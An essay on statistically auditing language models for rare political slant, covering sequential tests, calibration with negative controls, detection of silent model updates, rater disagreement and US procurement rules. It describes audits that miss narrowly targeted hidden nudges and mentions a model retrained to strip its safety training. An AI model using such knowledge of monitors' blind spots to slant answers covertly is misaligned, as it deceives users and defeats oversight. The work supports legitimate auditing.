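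Testing early reduces the auditor's power. If the new version's rate has doubled, MaxSPRT has a 69% chance of detecting this within 100,000 answers, while a single test at the end would have about an 80% chance. But when MaxSPRT signals, it needs only about 41,000 answers on average. Kulldorff and Silva argue that speed matters more than the final sample size once a product is in general use, since people outside the study are exposed to it every day. Raising the limit to 200,000 answers increases the power to 92%.

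A single flag among the first 116 answers would also trigger a signal, but few auditors would want to act on one flag. Requiring at least three flags lowers the critical value to 3.064. For a doubled rate, this raises the power from 69% to 73% and slightly shortens the average time to a signal.

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on the records of about eight million people, in which MaxSPRT found the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two negative-control drugs. More recently, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used MaxSPRT for monthly checks.

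This version of MaxSPRT depends heavily on the baseline rate. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the test treats this rate as known without error. If an auditor found five flags in 50,000 answers, the estimate would be 1 in 10,000, but the true rate could easily be 2 in 10,000. The test would then have a 69% chance of reporting an increase that never happened. The same paper deals with events that analysts count at one check and later withdraw. An auditor would face this problem whenever people overturned a judge's flags, and the simplest precaution is to have people confirm each flag before it enters the count.

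### Tests that stay valid whenever the auditor stops

MaxSPRT needs a limit fixed in advance, but an auditor may want to continue for as long as the model is in use. Newer tests allow this by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each answer before seeing it. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake can't be expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks, so reaching 20 is a signal at the 5% level. In general, the threshold is 1/α for a false-alarm rate of α.

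In the example, the auditor could bet that the rate has doubled. Each flag doubles the stake, and each answer without a flag shrinks it by about 0.01%. After five months the stake is 2¹¹ × e⁻⁵, or about 14, and after six it is 2¹⁴ × e⁻⁶, or about 41. The bet signals in the same month as MaxSPRT and needs no end date, but the result depends on the size of the increase the auditor bets on. An auditor who bet on a tenfold increase would have lost almost the whole stake by then, because that increase would produce 60 flags and there were only 14.

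Chugg and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the bet as results arrive. Their test compares the average scores of two groups, and each pair of results multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (score in group A − score in group B)

where scores run from 0 to 1 and λ, between −1 and 1, depends only on earlier results. An auditor could use it to compare the slant of answers to liberal and conservative users. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, it kept false alarms at the intended level and almost always found unfairness sooner than repeated permutation tests with the same false-positive rate.

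*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* uses betting to compare two versions of a language model. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how to bet on the difference between the two versions' scores. The researchers retrained Llama 3 to undo its safety training and tested for an increase in toxic text. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. The auditor can set a tolerance so small changes don't trigger a signal. But the researchers warn that the test is not designed to find highly isolated changes, so it may miss a nudge that appears only when the user mentions owning a restaurant.

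Zhou and colleagues' tests also let the auditor choose each new prompt based on earlier results. The tests check whether a system performs below a set standard on any group of prompts that makes up at least 5% of the total. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the problem was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. Those failures were large and involved common kinds of prompt, so proving rare slant would take far more answers. A pass proves little if the auditor searched poorly, and the researchers warn against presenting it as evidence that a system is sound.

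| Test | What the auditor fixes in advance | What a signal means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxSPRT | Baseline rate and maximum length | The rate of flags is above the baseline |
| Bet on a stated increase | Baseline rate and size of the increase | The same, with no maximum length |
| Chugg and colleagues | A score from 0 to 1 | Two groups receive different average scores |
| *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* | A score and a tolerance | Two versions' scores differ by more than the tolerance |
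| Zhou and colleagues | A minimum standard and a minimum group size | Some group of prompts falls below the standard |

An auditor can watch several topics at once by dividing the starting stake among them and adding up the results. The total gives one valid test for slant on any of the topics. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) develops tests for monitoring several streams in this way.

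### Errors that more data cannot remove

Sequential tests limit false alarms caused by chance, but they do not protect against systematic error, which pushes every sample in the same direction.

Suppose neither the old nor the new version of a model ever slants its answers, but the new one writes more emotively. The judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the old answers and 1.3 in 10,000 of the new ones. With 100,000 answers from each version, the auditor would expect 10 and 13 flags. The ratio is 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.0, so the auditor would rightly report no clear difference. With 10 million answers from each, the counts would be about 1,000 and 1,300, and the interval would run from 1.2 to 1.4, so the auditor would confidently but wrongly report that slant had increased. A sequential test would eventually lead to the same error.

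A judge's error rate can differ widely between the conditions being compared. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, one judge's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that tests on uncorrected judge scores produced many false positives when the judge favoured one group. Correcting the tests with prediction-powered inference kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. For rare slant, however, this correction needs an impractical number of human labels.

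### Calibrating with comparisons that have no effect

Drug-safety researchers can estimate systematic error without knowing its cause. They run their analysis on negative controls, which are comparisons where they believe no real effect exists. Any effect that appears must then be an error, and the spread of such errors indicates how far to trust the comparison of interest. The method, empirical calibration, works as follows:

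1. Choose a large set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100, and run exactly the same analysis on each.
2. Take the logarithm of each estimated ratio. With no error of any kind, every result would be zero.
3. Fit a bell curve to the systematic errors, with mean m and standard deviation s. The fit allows for the chance error in each estimate, so s measures only the variation that chance cannot explain.
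4. For the comparison of interest, take the log ratio b and its standard error e, and calculate

z = (b − m) / √(s² + e²)

The calibrated p-value is the probability that a value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds z. An ordinary p-value uses the same formula with m and s set to zero, which assumes the study has no systematic error.

Suppose the judge reads equal numbers of answers from the old and new versions of a model, and flags 38 of the old answers and 76 of the new ones. The ratio is 2, so b is 0.69 and e is 0.2. The ordinary p-value is about 0.0002. If the negative controls give m = 0.15 and s = 0.3, then z is 1.5 and the calibrated p-value is 0.07. The doubling is now less surprising, because with that much systematic error, comparisons with no effect can produce a ratio of 2. If the ratio stayed at 2, even an unlimited number of answers would lower the p-value only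 to about 0.035.

In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) combined calibration with MaxSPRT. They used US health records from the 2009–10 H1N1 influenza vaccination campaign and chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C, so every signal was a false alarm. They checked each outcome monthly for nine months. One design compared vaccinated people with patients in the previous year. The other, a self-controlled design, compared each person's first 28 days after vaccination with that person's other days.

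| Correction | False alarms, comparison with previous year | False alarms, self-controlled design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated looks only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Systematic error only (calibration) | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, correcting for systematic error removed more false alarms than correcting for repeated looks, and only the two corrections together brought the false alarm rate close to 5%. The percentages come from 93 outcomes, so the gap between 18.3% and 10.8% is seven false alarms. In simulations with systematic error, calibration also usually made the larger difference, but it often caused the test to miss more real effects.

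Judging by the last column, a better design seems to help more than a correction, because the self-controlled comparison had almost no systematic error to remove. The nearest equivalent for a model audit is to give both versions the same prompts in the same week and have the same judge label all the answers.

Conover, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Objective study validity diagnostics*, recommend using negative controls to decide whether to look at the main result at all. They average the absolute systematic error on the log scale and suggest redesigning the study if the average exceeds 0.25. The audit with m = 0.15 and s = 0.3 has an average absolute error of about 0.27, so by this rule the auditor should improve the comparison before reporting any p-value, calibrated or not.

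Calibration also assumes that the negative controls have the same errors as the comparison of interest. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, simulated studies with a hidden source of bias. Before calibration, only 31% of the 95% intervals contained the true effect. Calibration raised this to 91% when the same source also affected the negative controls, but only to 36% when it did not.

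### Negative controls for a model audit

An auditor of language models can create negative controls on demand, and each kind reveals a different error.

| Negative control | Error it reveals | Error it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model version tested twice on the same prompts | Random variation in the answers and the judge's labels | Anything that affects both runs equally, such as the judge's political lean |
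| Old and new versions compared on non-political prompts | False flags caused by changes in style, length or tone | Mistakes the judge makes only on political material |
| Political prompts with irrelevant details changed | Sensitivity to wording and format | Mistakes common to every wording |

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* includes a control of the first kind. The researchers ran each model twice with different random seeds, and the test reported a difference less than 5% of the time, which is good evidence that it handles noise correctly. But a judge that misses more slant in one direction than in the other will do so in both runs, so comparing them won't reveal the lean. A consistent lean can even look like accuracy. The three judges in *PoliticsBench*, for example, agreed closely when they scored a supposedly balanced answer as left-leaning.

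The auditor can test the judge for a lean by showing it pairs of texts that are identical except that the two parties are swapped. A judge without a lean should give the two texts in each pair opposite scores. Using ordinary political answers as neutral controls is harder, because people may dispute whether they are neutral.

Non-political prompts are the closest match to a negative control such as the bruised toe, which vaccination shouldn't cause. The auditor could choose 50 or more subjects, such as houseplants or spreadsheet formulas, and divide the new version's flag rate by the old one's for each. Nobody has to label these answers, because the two versions shouldn't differ in political slant on such subjects. But Schuemie and colleagues' negative controls averaged 8.5 cases each after vaccination. At a false-flag rate of 1 in 10,000, getting 8.5 false flags per subject would take 85,000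 answers per subject from the new version, or almost 8 million for 93 subjects.

Hwang and colleagues' result suggests that control subjects should be emotive. If the judge makes most of its mistakes on emotive language, calm questions about houseplants will reveal few of them. Complaints about noisy neighbours or arguments between football fans would be better controls, because they are heated but not political.

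An auditor who uses prompt changes as a negative control should vary only details that ought to make no difference, such as punctuation or the order of two unrelated requests. *BiAxisBias* (2026) shows how an auditor might vary prompts systematically. It kept 200 statements fixed while changing the task, role, perspective, sentiment and wording of the instructions, and collected 641,600 responses. Not all of these changes would suit a negative control, because a user's apparent outlook can change a model's answers.

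### When the model changes during the audit

A sequential test assumes that the auditor is still monitoring the same model. But as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, a provider can change a model without changing its endpoint, the address that outside programs use to reach it. To measure how often this happens, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

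Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace reported such probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model changes which one is more likely. The paper mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or a bad update. An auditor can use either method to decide when to run a fuller test, but neither shows whether a change was political, or even whether it affected the model or only the hardware.

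The auditor should normally start a new count after a change. Suppose a model has five flags in five months, exactly as expected, and an update then doubles the rate. Five months later, the full record has 15 flags against 10 expected, with an LLR of 1.1. Counting only from the update gives 10 flags against 5 expected, with an LLR of 1.9.

Each new count brings another chance of a false alarm. An auditor can keep the total chance below 5% by setting the threshold at 2.5% for the first test and halving it for each later one. However, the threshold falls to 0.02% by the eighth test, and a model may have eight updates in a year. If the auditor doesn't know when the model changed, Zhou and colleagues' approach is more practical. It divides the starting stake among bets that begin on different dates, so that one begins close to the change.

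To find out whether an update made slant more common, the auditor should compare the new version's rate with the old version's. To find out whether anything has changed since the update, the auditor needs a new baseline from the new version. The auditor should also compare every version with one fixed early baseline, because small increases can accumulate undetected. If each of ten updates raised the rate by 20%, the individual increases might all be too small to reach significance, but the final rate would be about six times the original. For some older models, outsiders could use the public record from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024.

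*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of prompts and a new one. It also suggests counting the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. That count would quickly show that a model had stopped discussing abortion, but not that its answers had become one-sided, so the auditor would still have to score their content.

Old baselines can mislead if events are now recorded differently. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of sequential monitoring in which an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. Recorded seizure rates had shifted strongly over the years, most likely because data collection had improved. An audit could go wrong in the same way if its judge were upgraded halfway through and began to detect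 omissions it used to miss. The auditor should keep the same judge for as long as possible, save every answer, and have any new judge relabel the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

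## When people disagree about what counts as slant

Doctors may argue about whether a drug caused a patient's liver injury, but they rarely argue about whether the patient has one. Blood tests show the damage, and everyone agrees that it is bad. Auditors of language models have no such test for slant. Two careful readers can agree on every fact about an answer, including what it leaves out, and still disagree about whether it is slanted because they hold it to different standards. The methods from drug safety all count cases, so a dispute about what qualifies as a case affects every result they produce.

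### One answer under four standards

A user asks a model whether rent control works. The model writes 200 words on the drawbacks (landlords build less and put off repairs) and 100 on the benefits (tenants can afford to stay in their homes). Suppose that 14 of the 20 best studies report mainly drawbacks, and that 60% of the public supports rent control.

| Standard | What the auditor compares | Result |
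| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space | 33% of the text is in favour, against a target of 50% | Slanted against rent control by 17 points |
| Fidelity to evidence | 67% of the text covers drawbacks, and 70% of the studies report mainly drawbacks | Not slanted |
| Match to public opinion | 33% of the text is in favour, and so is 60% of the public | Slanted against rent control by 27 points |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | An essay for rent control and an essay against it, each written on request | Depends on two other answers |

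Equal space is the easiest standard to apply, because it taklittle more than a word count. But it gives half the answer to any position that someone calls the other side. The United States once applied a similar rule to broadcasters. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, recounts in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Fairness Doctrine of 1949 required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics objected that it gave airtime to fringe opinions and led stations to avoid controversy, and the regulator repealed it in 1987. A model could satisfy an equal-space rule in the same way, by refusing to discuss politics. It could also equivocate, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. When a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini left the decision to each individual.

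Judging an answer by the evidence avoids that absurdity, but somebody has to decide which studies count. Evidence also covers only part of the question. Studies can estimate how many flats a city loses to rent control, but they can't settle whether a tenant's security matters more than a newcomer's chance of finding a home. Hall thinks models should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and set out the main perspectives when a question depends on values. He concedes that telling the two kinds of question apart is enormously difficult.

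Under the public-opinion standard, voters decide what counts as balanced, rather than experts or companies. The same answer could then be balanced in one state and slanted in another, or become slanted when public opinion changes. The standard also rewards a model for repeating popular mistakes.

Mirrored requests, as in Anthropic's test, show how well a model argues each side when asked, but not which side it favours when not assigned one. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured the two separately. They had 27 models write short essays on the statements of the Political Compass Test, first with no assigned role and then as people with eight kinds of extreme views. Another model rated how far each essay agreed with its statement. The first set of essays showed a model's default position, and the second showed the range of political positions it was willing to argue for.

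Gemini 2.0 Flash was well to the left and socially liberal by default (−5.1 on both axes, which run from −10 to 10), but it would argue for positions covering 67.5% of the map, more than any other model. DeepSeek-r1 was near the centre by default, at −1.4 and 1.2, but would argue for positions covering only 1.3%. An auditor who looked at defaults would call Gemini more slanted, while one who cared about access to every side's arguments would worry more about DeepSeek. The areas are approximate because Azzopardi and Moshfeghi did little repeat sampling, and they did not assess how well each model argued.

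### How readers perceive slant

Another approach is to let readers decide what counts as slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. They showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments of whether the answers were slanted and in which direction. The questions covered subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, on which people may accept the same facts but rank values differently.

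Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. Participants rated Google's models as close to neutral on average and perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's. One answer they saw as left-leaning, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

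Hall reports that in a later round, which used models released by late summer 2025, participants rated Grok as the furthest left. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted as higher quality.

These results are good evidence of how American readers perceive typical answers, but the method has weaknesses as a test for nudges. Someone who has never heard the deterrence argument, for example, won't notice that it is missing. Readers may also respond to tone. When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants perceived less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". A developer could probably improve its score by adding such words without changing which arguments the answers include. The sample is also too small to detect rare slant.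 Even if each of the 180,126 assessments had covered a different answer, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced only about 18 slanted answers, each judged by a single reader.

### Partisans who see the same coverage as hostile

A reader's politics can determine which way an answer seems to lean. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Each group also expected the reports to turn neutral viewers against its side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

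If this effect alone explained perceptions of chatbots, Democrats would see them as right-wing. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, most Democrats' ratings showed a slant in the same direction as Republicans', so the ratings must partly reflect the answers. The size of the perceived slant is less trustworthy than its direction. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to describe ChatGPT as biased against their own party. This difference could be due to a real left-wing lean, a hostile reading, or years of hearing politicians complain about technology companies.

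*Estimating Individuals' Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* finds that most of the variation in Americans' ratings of politicians and parties remains after adjusting for how each person uses the rating scale, so it comes from differences in what people perceive. The adjustment is needed because one person's "slightly left" may be another's "very left". To see how each person uses the scale, the method has everyone also rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people. If partisans' perceptions of chatbot answers differ in the same way, training raters on shared examples will reduce their disagreement but leave much of it in place.

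Readers perceive slant differently even when it is deliberate. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people checked news headlines with bots that the researchers had built to lean left or right. Most participants correctly perceived which way their bot leaned, and participants felt politically further from a bot built to lean against their own views. But the distance ratings for opposing and like-minded bots overlapped a great deal. The reported effect size (a Cliff's delta of 0.29) means that in a random pair of one person with an opposing bot and one with a like-minded bot, the first would report the greater distance only 29 percentage points more often than the second. Readers would presumably disagree even more about slant that nobody designed to be noticed.

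In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) try to measure slant without human raters. They use item response theory, an exam-scoring technique that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and they separate a model's refusals from its slanted answers. This removes the influence of raters' moods and loyalties, but someone still has to choose the statements and decide which responses count as left-wing.

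### How the choice of raters changes the rate

In a hypothetical audit, a Republican panel and a Democratic panel each read the same 400,000 answers in full. The Republican panel flags 120 as slanted to the left, and the Democratic panel flags 30.

| Panel | Flags | Rate per 10,000 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican | 120 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Democratic | 30 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.1 |

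The two intervals are far apart. Each correctly describes the sampling error in its own panel's rate, but neither reflects how much the rate depends on which panel the auditor hired. With 40 million answers, the intervals would be a tenth as wide, but the rates would still differ by a factor of four.

Even with a mixed panel, the measured rate depends on the panel's party make-up. If each answer goes to one randomly chosen reader, a panel that is two-thirds Republican will report about 2.25 slanted answers per 10,000, and one that is two-thirds Democratic will report 1.5. With 400,000 answers, the sampling interval around the midpoint of those two rates runs from about 1.5 to 2.4, so the panel's make-up matters about as much as chance. With 4 million answers, the interval shrinks to about 1.7 to 2.0, and the make-up matters more. Large audits therefore need to describe their raters as carefully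 as their samples.

### Whether slanted answers change opinions

Disputes about how to count slanted answers matter because those answers may influence people. Several experiments suggest that they can when the slant is strong. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) let people talk freely with a liberal, a conservative or an unbiased control model while making political decisions. People tended to move towards the biased model's side, including those whose own party was on the other side.

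A model may also shift people's political preferences without being instructed to. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites an experiment by Potter and colleagues (2024) in which Trump supporters leaned further towards Biden after debating with a model. In the experiment, 935 registered voters each had five exchanges with one of three models. The Democratic candidate's lead among them rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. If the whole change came from voters switching from one candidate to the other, about 2% of them switched, or roughly 18 people.

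This is much stronger exposure than rare, subtle slant. The participants talked directly about the candidates, and the views they reported right after a conversation may not last until election day. Someone who asks for a summary of a ballot measure and gets one lopsided paragraph will probably be affected less.

People may resist slant that they notice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment in which participants discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had been led to see it as biased against their party. The experiment changed participants' beliefs about the model, not the slant of its answers, so it doesn't prove that hidden slant persuades more than open slant. It does give auditors a reason not to assume that the answers readers complain about most are the most influential.

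### The smallest effect worth detecting

Before calculating a sample size, an auditor has to choose the smallest rate of slant that matters. One way is to work backwards from the consequences:

smallest rate = V / (C × s × d)

Here V is the number of changed votes that the auditor would consider serious, C is the number of political conversations before an election, and s is the share of people who change their vote after a slanted conversation. The net direction, d, is the share of slanted answers that favour one side minus the share that favour the other.

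With 50 million conversations, a limit of 1,000 votes, and slant that always favours the same side, the smallest rate that matters is 1 in 1,000 if s is 2%, as in the rough reading of Potter and colleagues' experiment. The auditor then needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If s is 0.2%, the rate is 1 in 100, and about 300 answers are enough. If s is 2% but 60% of slanted answers favour one side and 40% the other, d is 0.2 and the rate is 1 in 200. At s = 2%, a rate of 1 in 10,000 matters only if the auditor lowers the limit to 100 votes, which is reasonable for a close local election but strange for a national one.

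This calculation is a reason to look for slight, common slant. A lean in all 50 million conversations would also change 1,000 votes if it persuaded one person in 50,000. No experiment could confirm an effect that small, because by the usual formula for comparing two groups, detecting a change from 50% to 50.002% with 80% power would take almost 10 billion people per group, more than the world's population. An auditor can measure the lean itself with far fewer answers, but has to guess its effect by extrapolating from stronger slant.

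A one-sided summary misleads its reader even if it doesn't change a vote. An auditor who cares about fairness to each user would drop s and d from the formula and decide how many misleading answers are tolerable. Drug regulators also decide how much risk is acceptable, but they can usually weigh the harm against a benefit to the same patient.

### Ways to audit despite the disagreement

The most direct response is to report a separate rate for each definition. The answer about rent control would count towards the equal-space rate and the public-opinion rate but not the evidence rate, and readers could use whichever standard they accept. Some findings may hold under every definition. Barmettler, for example, compared models with Swiss parties using two ways of averaging politicians' answers. The levels of agreement differed by 3 to 8 percentage points between the two methods, but under both,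 the models' agreement fell from the left-wing parties to the right-wing ones. However, campaigners will quote whichever rate suits them. Reporting several rates also increases the number of comparisons, so the auditor should name the main definition in advance and correct for all the comparisons.

Politically balanced panels prevent one party from deciding every case. But a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans treats the midpoint between two American parties as neutral, which would make little sense in Switzerland and isn't obviously right in the United States. When one party is mistaken about a fact, the panel's average falls between the truth and the mistake. Such panels are also too expensive to read hundreds of thousands of answers. An auditor could have a model imitate the panel, but would need to check its ratings, because Hall reports that models' ratings of slant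 often diverge from people's.

A stricter rule greatly reduces false flags by counting an answer as slanted only if raters from opposing sides both flag it. If each side wrongly flags 1% of answers that are not slanted under the audit's definition, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.01% of those answers. But if only 1 in 10,000 answers is slanted, that is still about one false flag for every slanted answer. The false flag rate could also be higher than 0.01%, because emotive wording could annoy both sides, so their mistakes may not be independent.

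The stricter rule also misses most slant. Suppose Republicans catch 80% of left-slanted answers and Democrats catch 30%. If they judge independently, both flag only 24%. If Democrats catch 80% of right-slanted answers but Republicans catch only 15%, both flag 12%. A model that slants 50 answers each way would then have 12 confirmed as left-slanted and 6 as right-slanted, so it would appear to lean left. The confirmed cases are useful as a minimum that few people will dispute, but comparing the two directions is unfair if one party's raters are less willing than the other's to criticise their own side.

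The auditor can also measure change without calling it harm. If the share of text about the benefits of nuclear power rises from 50% to 52% after an update, people who disagree about the right share can still agree that it rose. Negative controls can help show that the rise is larger than the audit's own error. This method cannot settle whether the update introduced slant or corrected it, but it is probably the best basis for routine monitoring, because the auditor can publish the size and direction of each change and let readers judge. Both sides must still regard the share of text as a relevant measure, and someone who cares only about accuracy may not.

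### What the US government requires

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires US agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

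The second principle covers intention and concealment as well as balance, so it doesn't match any of the four standards for the rent-control answer. The order lets vendors meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A developer could therefore disclose a lean and still meet that requirement, and accidental slant might not break the rule against intentional bias. Counting slanted answers doesn't reveal what a developer intended or disclosed.

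*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets out how agencies should apply the order. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put compliance terms in every new contract for a language model and obtain at least four things from the vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. For riskier uses, agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests on pairs of political prompts. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

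Individual agencies have written this into contract language in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains the more detailed definition. By default, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance every year. If a contractor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or terminate the contract. The clause does not apply to the contracts under which companies run the department's laboratories and other sites.

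The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has moved the other way. Its June 2026 draft of an AI contract clause contained the "unbiased AI principles", and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government may run its own automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases biased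 output. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

A day later, the Pentagon issued contract templates for the two principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the risk of a purchase. A separate directive had ordered the department's AI office to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem.

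The executive order, the budget office's memo and the Energy Department's clause set no maximum rate of slant and no sample size for tests. A contractor that tested 500 answers and found no slant could report a clean result, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The word "systematically" is also open to dispute, since it arguably excludes a model that slants 1 answer in 10,000 at random, half to each side, but covers one whose slanted answers are just as rare and all go to restaurant owners. A rule against disfavouring any viewpoint conflicts with truth-seeking whenever a viewpoint is factually wrong.

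### For and against official standards

The argument for such rules starts from the government's position as a buyer. When an agency uses a model to draft letters or answer the public's questions, it is speaking to citizens of every party in the model's words. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The government can also use contracts to obtain evidence that outside auditors rarely get, such as system prompts and the methods behind a company's bias tests. Hall argues that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own models, and a large customer is in a good position to demand something better.

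Critics focus on the lack of a definition of neutrality. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, and its partners urged GSA to remove the principles from its draft. EPIC argues that requiring neutrality without defining it could make models less accurate and reliable, and that letting the government judge compliance by its own benchmarks invites political misuse. A developer at risk of losing a contract might adjust its model to please whichever administration is in power. The order does little to ease that worry, because its named example of dogma is one side's ideology. Hall, who favours better measurement, also warns that efforts to remove bias could become censorship.

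The two-panel calculation supports the critics on this point. An agency that can choose its raters after seeing a model's answers could report a rate of 3 in 10,000 or a quarter of that, and count honestly in both cases. GSA's final clause still allows assessments of "other factors determined by the Government", so dropping the disputed phrase has not removed this discretion. An agency could give up most of it by publishing its definition of slant, panel make-up, sample size and maximum rate before testing, and applying them to every vendor. It should keep some prompts secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. Rules that require vendors to disclose their tests and report changes are easier to defend than rules that require neutrality, because officials can check disclosure without first agreeing on what a neutral answer looks like.
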